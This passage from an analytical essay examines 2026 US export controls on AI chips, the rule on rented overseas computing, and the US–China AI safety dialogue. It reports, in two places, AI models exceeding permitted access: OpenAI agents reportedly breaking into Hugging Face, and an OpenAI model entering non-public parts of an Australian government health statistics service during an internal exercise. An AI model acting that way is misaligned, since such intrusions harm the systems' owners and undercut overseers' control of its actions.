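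In October 2023 BIS barred exports of advanced chips to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China. BIS did not state whether that included a customer who only rented the chips, and many companies assumed it did not. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then rose into the top ten importers of American AI chips. A commentary in the National Law Review (2026) attributes this rise mainly to data centres built to serve Chinese customers, though smugglers probably took some of the chips too.

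The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, forecast that by the end of 2027 China would get nearly a third of its advanced computing power from rented data centres abroad and another 7 per cent from smuggled chips, The Straits Times reported. These figures are estimates, because neither side of the trade has much reason to publicise it, and they describe what would have happened without the new rule. If the renting stopped, China would lose less than that rented share of its computing power, because its companies would replace some of the rented chips with Huawei's.

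### The AI Diffusion Rule

BIS first tried to deal with rented computing in the AI Diffusion Rule, which it published in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, BIS wanted to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while still supplying countries and companies that accepted safety and security conditions. The rule sorted countries into three tiers.

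| Tier | Members | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The United States and 18 close allies, such as Britain, Japan and the Netherlands | Largely without a licence |
| 2 | Most other countries, including Singapore, Israel and Poland | About 790 million TPP per country up to 2027, plus whatever approved data-centre companies brought in |
| 3 | Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo | Presumption of denial |

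The tier 2 allowance came to about 50,000 H100s per country. A cloud company from tier 1 could get approval to build data centres beyond that limit if it met security standards, kept at least 75 per cent of its AI computing power in tier 1 countries and put no more than 7 per cent in any one tier 2 country. American companies also had to keep half of their AI computing power in the United States. This condition looks like industrial policy, although a security official could argue that data centres are easier to guard in the United States than abroad.

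BIS's Diffusion Rule also controlled the weights of models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, unless the developer had published them. A Chinese company could still have rented chips in Malaysia to train a model, but if the model exceeded that threshold, sending the company its weights would have required a licence.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. On 13 May, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. Industry and allied governments had been protesting, according to Morrison Foerster. BIS said the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with the dozens of countries in tier 2. Those reasons are commercial and diplomatic, and BIS did not argue that the danger from rented chips had passed. The replacement it promised took eighteen months to arrive.

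### What 12 million TPP amounts to

The replacement took effect on 19 November 2026. Anyone who sends advanced chips to a data centre outside the United States now needs a licence if they know that the centre gives, or will give, Chinese and other D:5 companies access to more than 12 million TPP, summed over all the chips it makes available to them. An H100 scores 15,832 on the manufacturer's exact figures, so the 758th chip exceeds the threshold (12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 757.96), slightly above the rounded figure of 750. The National Law Review calculated that it takes fewer of the newer chips to reach the threshold.

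| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

A training run of 10^25 operations would take 758 H100s, the most that fit under the threshold, about five months at full speed and more than a year at the speeds developers actually achieve. DeepSeek trained V3 in a little under two months on 2,048 H800s, which add up to about 32 million TPP, almost three times the threshold. Staying below the threshold would have stretched the same run to about five months. A Chinese company can therefore still rent enough computing to train a model like V3 if it accepts a slower run, but not enough to keep up with developers who use a hundred times as many chips.

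The threshold is much lower than earlier ones. The Diffusion Rule would have let a customer buy 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. In May 2025 BIS advised sellers to look closely at data centres of more than 10 megawatts. If each H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling, a 10-megawatt site could power roughly 7,000 of them.

A size threshold suggests that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was worried about the training of powerful models and was willing to ignore small users. That fits the security reasons in its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which mentions weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and disinformation. It also lists "algorithmic theft", which is at least partly a commercial injury. The threshold fits Sullivan's aim of the largest possible lead equally well, since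 Chinese companies would catch up through large training runs.

According to WilmerHale, BIS adds together the access that all covered companies receive at a data centre, which weakens the security reading somewhat. If twenty small Chinese firms rent 40 H100s each, together they use 800, and the operator's next shipment needs a licence even though none of the firms could train anything dangerous.

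### Linked data centres and the customer's customers

A Chinese developer might try to stay under the threshold by renting 700 chips in each of ten data centres. BIS therefore adds up the chips in "linked data centers", meaning sites that share work over a network as if they were one. If the ten sites aren't linked, each stays below the threshold, and the developer can use its 7,000 chips to answer users' questions but can't easily train a single model on all of them. The distinction between linked and unlinked sites follows the technical difference between training and running a model quite closely, and it is the best evidence in the rule that its drafters were thinking about what the chips could be used to make.

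The seller of the chips has to find out who is renting them by collecting the data centre's own checks on its customers, including whether anyone in China or another D:5 country owns or controls them. If the data centre refuses, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a violation unless the seller can resolve the doubt first. An operator that begins renting to Chinese companies above the threshold needs a licence even if it has had the chips for years. Operators that were already doing so had 90 days from 19 November to get one.

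Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the controls also cover access by a customer with no Chinese owner if that customer trains a model for a Chinese company or supplies one to it. A start-up in Jakarta that rents chips and sells an accounting assistant to a firm in Shenzhen could create a problem for the American company that sold the servers. BIS needs some provision of this kind, because a developer in Beijing could otherwise hire a foreign firm to do its training, but this one also covers a good deal of ordinary business.

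BIS also claimed that part of the control was not new, because the 2023 phrase "for an entity" had always covered a Chinese company that used more than half of a data centre's computing power. It advised companies in breach to report themselves. Either test can apply without the other. Suppose a Malaysian data centre has 10,000 H100s and rents 1,000 of them to a Chinese company. That is only a tenth of the centre's capacity, but the chips total 15.8 million TPP, so the new control applies. If a smaller centre has 1,000 chips and rents out 600, the total is only 9.5 million TPP, but the share is 60 per cent, so by BIS's reading the arrangement has been unlawful since 2023. Morrison Foerster calls such claims about past deals contestable, and the old guidance on cloud computing is an obvious reason to contest them.

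### The exemption for recommender systems

BIS exempted computing that serves only "commercial recommender systems", programs that choose which products or videos to show a user. The exporter must report the arrangement, and the program must do nothing except rank, filter or suggest, so a system that generates new content does not qualify. BIS explained that these systems, which online retailers and social media companies use, "do not pose the same national security threat".

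Washington would be unlikely to have exempted recommendation systems if it had wanted to damage Chinese internet companies, since several of them earn most of their money from the advertising and goods that recommendations sell. The exemption is also a change from the October 2022 rule, which made no allowance for retailers. A data centre in a third country is easier to supervise than one in China, because its operator can see who is renting and has a reason to care what BIS thinks.

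The exemption is narrow, though. Chinese hospitals, carmakers and software companies remain covered, and so does any retailer that wants its own chatbot. American sellers also benefit, because Chinese companies can keep renting chips for recommendations in data centres that buy from Nvidia. The "exclusively" condition is hard to enforce overnight, when few people are shopping and the same chips could be used to train something else.

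### Five countries and the Emirates

Exporters now need a licence to send the chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the chips are for, because BIS sees a high risk that someone will pass them on to China. A second commentary in the National Law Review (2026) says officials will consider factors including how well each country controls its own exports and works with BIS on enforcement. Singapore's inclusion is reasonable on that measure, since its police say that it does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, although it does not condone companies using it to evade them, according to IBTimes UK's *Scott Bessent Reportedly Presses Lutnick Over Nvidia Customer*.

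Buyers whose ultimate parent is American are exempt in all five countries, as long as the seller files monthly reports. A Malaysian cloud company must therefore wait for a licence that an American competitor in Malaysia does not need. Washington can inspect and punish American companies more easily, which is a fair security reason for treating them differently, but the exemption also gives them a commercial advantage in some of the fastest-growing markets for data centres. BIS did not favour American companies in the control on renting itself. An American company running a data centre in Singapore faces the same 12 million limit on Chinese customers as any other operator.

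The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has warned that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or stricter licensing. It was more lenient with the United Arab Emirates, and in July 2026 approved the Emirati government and certain companies to receive advanced chips without a licence. Other Emirati buyers need a licence under the November rule. BIS justified the approval by citing the country's military partnership with the United States and its promise to prevent diversion. In the same announcement, published in its *News and Updates*, BIS mentioned that the Emirates had reaffirmed a commitment to match its own data-centre spending with investment in the United States. An Asian government comparing its position with the Emirates' could easily conclude that investment buys access, even if the military partnership mattered more.

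The controls also affect chip designers in friendly countries. BIS tightened the rules for factories that make advanced chips for outside designers, to stop Chinese companies from having their own designs made abroad. Holland & Knight warns that this will immediately disrupt designers in Israel unless BIS has already approved them.

Chinese companies can still rent chips inside the United States, because those chips do not leave the country. This apparent gap in a security measure probably reflects the limits of export law more than any wish to send customers to American data centres, although it may well have that effect.

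### The same chips, sold and rented

The rule is hard to reconcile with the H200 licences. By 11 May 2026 BIS had approved the export of 879,868 H200s and similar AMD chips to companies with Chinese ties, out of more than 3.4 million requested, according to a congressional report described in WFTV's *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports*. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which the Pentagon says have ties to the Chinese military. Alibaba was therefore allowed to own about a hundred times as many H200s in China as it could rent in Malaysia without triggering the new control.

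A BIS spokesperson defended the licences by citing the extra security conditions in the January rule, and an approved licence does not mean a completed sale. Chinese companies could rent newer chips than the H200, so a rule on renting still has a purpose despite the sales. But H200s also count toward the threshold, and it is hard to see why 758 of them would be more dangerous rented in Johor than owned in Hangzhou. On the day BIS released the rental rule, President Trump defended the sale of older chips as "a good thing, not a bad thing", CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* reports. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Friday that the proper restrictions were now in place.

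The simplest explanation is that different officials made the two decisions. Commerce had run the H200 scheme, but according to BIS, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule on rented computing.

### Treasury against Commerce

The Treasury and Commerce departments had been arguing about Megaspeed, a Singapore company that reportedly bought more than $4 billion of Nvidia's advanced chips and rented computing power to Chinese customers. American investigators suspect that it also helped divert chips to China, which the company denies. On 13 November Bessent told CNBC that the Treasury, State and Defense departments and the US Trade Representative had wanted for months to restrict exports to Megaspeed, but that "Commerce has the pen". Boston 25 News' *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chip exports* (2026) called his remarks an unusually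 public rebuke of a fellow cabinet member.

*Inside Bessent's Situation Room confrontation with Lutnick over China chip security* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reported that Bessent had already challenged Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about Megaspeed at a White House meeting. Commerce denies that the conversation took place. According to IBTimes UK's summary of the story, people familiar with the matter said Lutnick had resisted acting against the company because doing so might escalate trade tensions with China. UA.News' *US restricts Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips*, citing the South China Morning Post, reports that Trump suggested the same motive. Christopher Padilla, a former senior Commerce official, called it unprecedented for BIS to distance itself from its own rule.

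If these accounts are right, a colleague who was protecting a trade truce blocked, for months, officials who believed that Megaspeed was a security problem. That would be a form of bargaining, although nobody in Beijing had to ask for anything. It would also mean that a finance ministry pushed for the control while the agency that enforces controls held back, the opposite of what their names suggest.

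The Treasury wasn't motivated only by the danger either. The Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026) reports that Bessent wanted to signal resolve, and that he got the rule hours before leaving for the summit in Shenzhen, where he was to discuss AI safety with Chinese officials. The scandal over Jensen Huang also made it harder for anyone to object, because the woman involved was a former Megaspeed executive.

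The scandal can explain the rule's timing but not its origin. The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China's Remote Access* reported that a small group was already working on the rule in August. Four days before the release, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported that Commerce itself was completing the text and hoped to answer its critics with it. That is hard to reconcile with BIS's statement that others wrote the rule, and both departments had a reason to shape the story.

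The dispute over the rule probably mattered more to Beijing than the rule's text. BIS will review data centre licences case by case, with no presumption of denial, so Washington can loosen the control considerably without amending it. A Chinese negotiator who knows that one faction wanted the rule and another delayed it has good reason to keep asking for relief. By the reasoning behind the separation prediction, this makes settling for a safety agreement alone less attractive.

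### Whether BIS had the authority

The Export Control Reform Act gives BIS power over exports, but the old guidance treated renting computing power as a service rather than an export. BIS therefore regulates the chips. Its regulations already define a change in an item's use or user within a foreign country as a kind of transfer, which can need a licence. BIS now says an operator makes such a transfer when it begins serving Chinese customers above the threshold, even though the chips have not moved.

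WilmerHale doubts that the Act extends this far. BIS had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give it power over remote access to controlled technology. The House of Representatives passed the bill by an overwhelming majority in January 2026, as Li reported in *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*, but it has not become law. BIS has since used the power without waiting for Congress to grant it, which raises the question of whether it ever had that power.

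BIS can reply that a new law would only have clarified its position, and that it has long attached conditions to how foreign buyers use American goods. This argument is strongest for new shipments, because BIS can tell a US seller what it may not support, and weakest for an operator that bought its chips lawfully years ago and has only signed a new customer.

Courts may never settle whether the rule exceeds the agency's powers, because Congress exempted decisions under the Act from most ordinary judicial review. That doubt makes the rule easier for a later administration to give up, or for a trade negotiator to offer as a concession. It doesn't make the rule less of a security measure, since an agency can exceed its powers while sincerely trying to protect security.

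### The order on Mythos 5 and Fable 5

A government that wants to keep AI from a rival can also control access to the finished model. Foreign users can send questions and receive answers while the weights stay on the developer's own computers. In June 2026 the US government restricted foreign access to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, citing cybersecurity.

That reason fits this kind of control better than it fits a limit on chips. A chip can train any sort of model, but officials can test a particular model for the ability to find and exploit software flaws. If the model has that ability, an attacker needs only an account to use it. An American company also lost foreign customers because of the order, which counts against a commercial motive.

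The restriction, however, hit allies as well as rivals. To find flaws in its own systems before criminals do, a bank in Frankfurt needs the same ability that Washington feared, and losing the model leaves it less safe. Nationality is also a crude way to identify attackers, who can steal an American customer's password or work through an American company. Judged by who is denied access, the order did worse than the rule on rented computing, which at least targets companies from embargoed countries.

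Washington later eased the order. The danger may still have been real, since a developer can add safeguards and defenders can repair their software in the meantime. The possibility of losing access was enough reason for allied governments to reconsider how far to rely on American models. Chinese buyers of the H200 face much the same calculation. An ally can protect itself by paying for its own models or by using models whose weights it can download and keep, and either choice reduces Washington's influence over how the ally uses AI.

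The episode also matters for joint testing, because even close allies can test models together only if their experts can use them. An order that treats every foreigner as a possible attacker puts tests like the British and American one of 2024 at risk among the countries most willing to do them, unless it exempts the testers.

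## The US–China AI dialogue of 2026

Two years after the Geneva talks, where Chinese officials had quickly turned to export controls, the two governments resumed discussing the dangers of AI. Between May and November 2026 they agreed to hold a regular dialogue and open a channel for reporting AI incidents, and American officials announced a shared position on AI in military decisions. Neither side said much about chip controls in what it published about the talks, although Washington kept most of the controls in force and tightened one three days before the presidents met in Shenzhen.

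### From Beijing to New York

President Trump visited Beijing in mid-May. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the two countries would "set up a protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, according to MacCarthy and Schonander. On 19 May, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun confirmed only that the presidents had agreed to a dialogue between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The newsletter aisafetychina noted that the announcement gave no scope or content. Before the summit, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, had hinted at a broad agenda, calling for a "race to the top" on safety.

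Accounts differ on who wanted the talks. A news summary in HeadTopics' *US-China Semiconductor Chip Talks* credits China with proposing a formal mechanism before the May summit. According to Asia Times (2026), after Reuters reported in July that officials would meet in September, Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington had asked for talks because it feared that Beijing, which had just formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at a conference in Shanghai, was gaining the upper hand. Neither account is strong evidence, because governments that expect to bargain like to appear to have been approached by the other side.

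Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September. The Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade* reported that the United States proposed a mechanism for the two countries to notify each other of national security incidents involving AI, and that they agreed to set up a dialogue. The next day Bessent said he wanted both governments to agree on the leading dangers, such as "uncontrollable agents" and non-state actors, according to *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*. He mentioned a recent case in which OpenAI's AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI tools, and blamed OpenAI's management.

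At the same time, the two governments were quarrelling over AI. American officials and companies accused Chinese firms of systematic distillation, or training a cheaper model on the answers of a stronger one. Beijing called the accusation groundless and threatened to retaliate if Washington acted on it. According to The Business Times, China's Foreign Ministry had also called American technology leaders' appeals to slow AI development "fear-mongering".

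A security official and a diplomat led the American side in Geneva, but Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led it in 2026. China's Commerce Ministry described the New York meeting as the first AI dialogue "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism", according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and He Lifeng also lead the trade talks.

This arrangement reversed the usual classification. Officials who negotiate tariffs handled the dangers of AI, including cyberattacks and loss of control, while chips, which companies buy and sell, stayed off the trade agenda as a security matter. The arrangement also removed the safeguard that Charles Lipson saw in separate bureaucracies, because Bessent and He could have traded chips for an incident channel in the same talks.

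### The Washington summit

Xi Jinping made a state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September. On the day the presidents met, Trump posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is". *‘Under human control’* in The Business Times presents this as a sign that Trump still opposed guardrails. Xi said that both countries had the capability and responsibility to keep AI under human control.

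The official US and Chinese accounts of the agreement match closely. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the White House announced a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", a further exchange by November and a bilateral channel for incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) lists the same three items. After the Geneva talks, by contrast, each side had mainly listed its own complaints.

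The two governments used different terms for the subject of the dialogue. The White House said the leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence", which Trump prefers because he thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake. Chinese officials went on saying "artificial intelligence". Most specialists use "superintelligence" for systems far beyond human ability, a much narrower subject than AI. The difference is harmless if Washington uses the term for all AI systems, but the governments have not published a definition.

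### What the presidents agreed in Shenzhen

According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent told an audience in New York on 10 November that he expected the next round to include an exchange of best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, and a way for each government to alert the other directly to serious incidents. These measures correspond to the two least demanding levels of safety cooperation. China's public summary of the September agreement did not list the work on testing or human judgment.

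Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. According to the Chinese account, summarised in The Straits Times' *China’s Xi says US should do ‘right thing’ on Taiwan* (2026), Xi called for closer coordination to prevent AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. The Chinese Foreign Ministry also said Trump wanted to cooperate on "super intelligence", but it described no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The White House had not published its own account when the first reports of the meeting appeared.

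Two reported agreements go further than the Chinese text. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that the presidents had agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. BigGo is a news aggregator, and it did not list the guardrails. Without a text from either government setting out the guardrails, the phrase is best read as describing the mood of the meeting.

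Bessent described the other agreement to the television channel CNBC on 20 November. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". However, VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

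The two halves of Bessent's description set different limits. A ship's air defence system that fires at an incoming missile within seconds makes a military decision, but few people would call the shot a major military action. The first half would therefore forbid the system to fire on its own, while the second would probably allow it. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work or who would monitor it, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted. The 2024 Lima promise covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons, but the White House did put it in writing.

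Bessent also said that rivalry over AI would not affect the military agreement, because the agreement had "nothing to do with competition". He was probably right about its broadest form, which requires little change from a cautious army. A precise version would be harder to separate from competition. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that the Chinese army wants AI to decide faster than its adversaries, and a rule requiring a person to approve each step would slow it down.

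At the same summit, Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. He called the technology "almost completely good", though with some bad elements that needed watching. Xi had called in July for shared rules and technical standards, and Guo said in September that the United Nations should play the central role, according to Yeni Safak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*. A bilateral dialogue suits Trump because it can produce alerts and conversations without binding American companies.

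His position makes mutual limits on training unlikely while he is in office, whatever happens to the chip controls. This looks like Deadlock, since one side prefers racing to mutual limits. China's preference is less clear. Its Foreign Ministry scorned the idea of slowing down when American executives proposed it, and Beijing risks little by calling for global rules as long as Washington is certain to refuse them.

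### One session, or two

China's Commerce Ministry said on 28 September that He and Bessent had already held the first formal session and that the next would take place before the end of November, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. The White House's reference to a "next" exchange also implies that a first had taken place, although Yeni Safak, a Turkish newspaper, described the November talks as inaugural. The first session was one item in several hours of talks that also covered trade and investment.

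It is less clear whether the second session took place. UDN, a Taiwanese news site, reported on 21 November that both sides had set it for 27 November. On 24 November, a caption to Gilad Abiri's article in Caixin, a Chinese business magazine, still gave only the month. Neither government appears to have published an account of a November session by early December, so the deadline may have passed without a session, or one may have taken place unannounced.

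The incident channel is at a similar stage. *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026) points out that the governments have not said who would staff it, what counts as a reportable incident or what either side should do after an alert. Officials have also described its scope inconsistently. Bessent spoke of national security incidents in September and of serious incidents involving a country's models in November, while Chinese statements refer to AI-related incidents.

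The wording matters because the two governments could judge the same incident differently. OpenAI said that during an internal exercise in June 2026, one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health insurance statistics. The company found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. If the service had been Chinese, an American official could have decided that the intrusion was harmless, was not a national security incident and need not be reported. A Chinese official who found traces of it in the system's logs might well have disagreed.

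EconoTimes reported that Christopher LaRoche, writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, warned that without shared criteria one government could mistake a technical event for an attack. The convention on nuclear accidents is triggered by radiation that could cross a border, but the AI channel has no agreed equivalent. The channel could still be useful before the two governments agree on a trigger, since an official could call the other side to ask about an event.

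### How chips left the agenda

In the Biden years Chinese leaders raised chip controls at one meeting after another. In 2026 the public record is very different.

| Meeting | Chip controls | Result for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Chinese delegation protested, and by American accounts asked for relief | An exchange of views |
| Lima, November 2024 | Xi objected in his opening remarks | Human control of nuclear launch decisions |
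| Beijing, May 2026 | Not discussed, according to the US Trade Representative; Trump gave both answers | Agreement to hold a dialogue |
| New York, September 2026 | Not raised in the AI talks, according to the US Trade Representative | First session; incident channel agreed |
| Washington, September 2026 | Absent from both sides' summaries | Presidents confirmed both |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Absent from the Chinese account, though China's ministries had protested that week | Reported agreement on military decisions |

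Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, explained the American position more often than any other official. In an interview published by Semafor in April, a month before the Beijing summit, he said that export controls would not be on the table there because they were "national security decisions", and added that "the Chinese always raise these things" (*Greer*, 2026).

Greer told CNBC on 25 September that controls "that are national security issues" were off the table, but the remark is ambiguous. He could have meant that every export control is a national security issue, or that Washington would still discuss the ones that are not. The Straits Times' *Details on US, China trade talks to come on Sept 28* (2026) reported that high-tech chips were left out to protect technological advantages. That reason is closer to Jake Sullivan's wish for the largest possible lead than to the aim of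 keeping chips from an army.

After the Beijing summit, Greer also called the controls "fluid" and said that the decision on Nvidia's H200 chip had to balance security against the benefit of overseas markets, according to The Standard's *Chip export controls not major topic in China talks*. Fudan University records Trump saying on 15 May that the controls "didn't come up", and then that they did and that "something could happen on that".

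Most of the evidence that Beijing kept quiet about the controls comes from Greer, who had a reason to show that he had conceded nothing, but Chinese statements support his account. The Foreign Ministry published its protest after Geneva, but after the Washington summit it listed eight results without mentioning controls, The Korea Times reported. Officials may have said more in private, since Paul Triolo, a technology policy adviser at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, suspects that domestic politics kept both governments from acknowledging progress on controls. Foreign Minister Wang Yi said after the summit that the two countries should not take a "defensive posture" towards each other in AI.

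### Four explanations for the silence

Commentators and officials have offered four main reasons for the change. The controls may no longer be open to bargaining because they are labelled security measures. China may need American chips less. Anthropic's Mythos, a model with alarming cyber abilities, may have made talks more valuable. Or the two presidents may get on well enough to keep the dispute out of their meetings.

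The earlier example of holding out shows why choosing between these explanations is so difficult. In that example, refusing to sign a safety agreement without chip relief made sense if the chance of success was above 0.23. Suppose Beijing at first put that chance at 0.3. Each explanation changes one number in the example.

| What changes | Value of safety agreement | Value of chip relief | Chance needed to justify holding out | Beijing's estimate | Best choice |
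|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 10 | 0.23 | 0.30 | Hold out |
| Washington plainly refuses to bargain | 3 | 10 | 0.23 | 0.10 | Sign |
| Chinese chips improve | 3 | 2 | 0.60 | 0.30 | Sign |
| Both governments fear new models | 6 | 10 | 0.38 | 0.30 | Sign |
| Holding out would cost goodwill worth 4 | 3 | 10 | 0.54 | 0.30 | Sign |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern does not depend on them. Any of the four changes can lead Beijing to sign without mentioning chips, so its signature does not show which of them occurred. We would expect the changes to differ in their other effects.

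Chinese officials kept raising the export controls during the years when the Biden administration defended them as security measures and did not offer to trade them away. They went quiet after Trump had used the H20 chip in a trade deal and approved sales of the H200 for a fee. This is nearly the opposite of what we would expect if presenting the controls as security measures had kept Beijing from raising them. Beijing may still have gone quiet because it concluded that it could not bargain for anything better than the H200, which Bessent said in November remained the most powerful chip China could buy after Trump took a "very firm line". But Trump told Fox News that week that the United States might sell Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, in two or three years, which gives China a reason to wait.

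If self-reliance is the explanation, China will care little about chips it can replace and a great deal about things it can't yet make. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, favours this explanation, and told the South China Morning Post that the biggest change was China's confidence in its own chip industry. Foreign suppliers had 34 per cent of China's AI server market in 2025, and TrendForce expects their share to fall to about a fifth in 2026. Beijing's refusal of most of the H200s also fits this explanation. Market share is a flawed measure, though, because it reflects Beijing's limits on buying American chips as well as the quality of Chinese ones. Reuters reported in May that shortages of computing power had forced many Chinese AI services to ration use, so China still has a use for foreign chips, even if it doesn't want to depend on them.

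If alarm over Mythos drove the dialogue, we would expect talks centred on dangerous models and some urgency about practical arrangements. The talks did centre on dangerous models. Bessent's agenda was about out-of-control agents and non-state actors, and the South China Morning Post (2026) reported in May that rapid progress had heightened both countries' worries about misuse. Mark MacCarthy also cites a recent report from an expert group linked to China's internet regulator that assesses frontier risks in much the same terms as Western laboratories do. But there is little evidence of urgency, since six months after the Beijing summit nobody had said publicly what should trigger an alert.

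Alarm also has two opposing effects. Chinese fear of new models makes Beijing keener to sign, as in the table. American fear makes China's signature more valuable to Washington, which gives Beijing more reason to ask for chips in return. The explanation works only if Chinese officials were worried too, and the evidence for that is weaker than the evidence about Americans.

Personal rapport between Xi and Trump would make relations warmer on every subject, and Beijing would blame others for new controls. Xi met Trump at the airport in Shenzhen, the first time he had done so for a foreign leader since taking power in 2012. According to NDTV, Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told Bloomberg that "Trump is Xi's best option", because Chinese officials saw divisions within his administration as the source of the latest curbs. On this view, Beijing is still bargaining, but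 more quietly and with Trump, the one person who can overrule the rest of his administration.

But Trump and Xi were also the presidents during the tariff and minerals fights of 2025. The difference by 2026 was the truce they had made in Busan, which either side could wreck, though it would also hurt itself by doing so. Triolo says that Chinese officials regard any new control as a breach of that truce and probably sought assurances about it in September. If they believe they already have a promise, they have less need to keep bringing up the controls.

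The evidence that the security label explains Beijing's silence on the old controls is the weakest, while the evidence for self-reliance and the truce is better. Alarm over new models seems to have done more to start the dialogue than to keep chips out of it.

### The November rule as a test

The rule on rented computing is close to an experiment. BIS released it on 16 November, China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures the next day, and Trump and Xi met on 19 November, the day the rule took effect. Bessent, who had pushed for the rule, also led the US side of the AI dialogue and sat beside Trump at the meeting.

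Commentators disagreed beforehand about the prospects for AI safety cooperation. The Bloomberg columnist Catherine Thorbecke wrote on 12 November that the scandal over Nvidia's chief executive, which made new controls likely, had ended "already faint hopes" for it. A day later, MacCarthy (2026), in *Despite Huang Scandal, US-China AI Safety Dialogue Still Seems on Track*, predicted that Washington would tighten controls but that the dialogue would survive.

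The summit's outcome supported MacCarthy's view. China went ahead with the meeting and included AI in its account of it, and Xi said only that the two countries should manage disagreements they could not resolve at once and prevent conflicts from escalating. *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (News, 2026) reports that agriculture officials met in Beijing on 23 and 24 November. China also extended its suspension of the metals ban. These events count against the strong form of the distrust prediction, in which a new control stops safety talks. They do not show which of the four explanations is right, because all four allow for the meeting.

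There are several reasons not to rely on it heavily. China was hosting the leaders of 21 economies that week, and three days left very little time to call off a summit that officials had prepared for months. Refusing to meet Trump would have embarrassed Xi as well. Reporters had also described the rule before its release, so Beijing could have decided on its reaction in advance.

The summit was also separate from the AI dialogue. If officials did not meet on 27 November as planned, the rule may have done damage that was not visible at the summit, though ordinary scheduling could equally explain a delay. The presidents discussed AI only in general terms, and the distrust prediction is that this kind of cooperation will survive longest. Nobody tried to arrange joint testing or a limit on training that week, so the summit does not show whether the rule would have prevented either.

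The rule has also had little effect so far, because data centres that already served large Chinese customers have until mid-February 2027 to obtain licences. China's restraint is temporary too, since the truce and the metals suspension both expire in January. It is unclear whether the robot controls of 30 November were a reply. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

The MATCH Act, which the Senate has added to its annual defence bill, could distinguish between two of the explanations for Beijing's silence on chips better than the November rule did. The act would press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to restrict more of the chip-making machines they sell to China. Chinese factories still need those machines, so if self-reliance explains the silence, the act should prompt Chinese officials to raise chips again in talks on AI. If the security label explains it,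 they should stay silent, because a president finds it harder to give up a control in negotiations when Congress has written it into law.

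## Proposals to link chip controls and safety agreements or keep them apart

In November 2026 Scott Bessent pushed for a new chip control while leading the American side of the AI dialogue. Analysts had been arguing since the spring about whether a government can do both well. Some call the controls a safety measure in their own right. Others want to tighten them before negotiating, trade them for a safety agreement, or keep them out of the talks. Each position depends on a view of what the controls are for, though its supporters don't always state that view.

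### Chips as uranium

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that countries can limit who gets dangerous AI by tracking advanced chips, much as securing uranium let them decide who got the means to build a bomb. They want governments to monitor shipments, keep inventories and use features such as geolocation, which lets a chip report roughly where it is. On this view, a chip control is a safety measure because it reduces the number of people who could cause a catastrophe.

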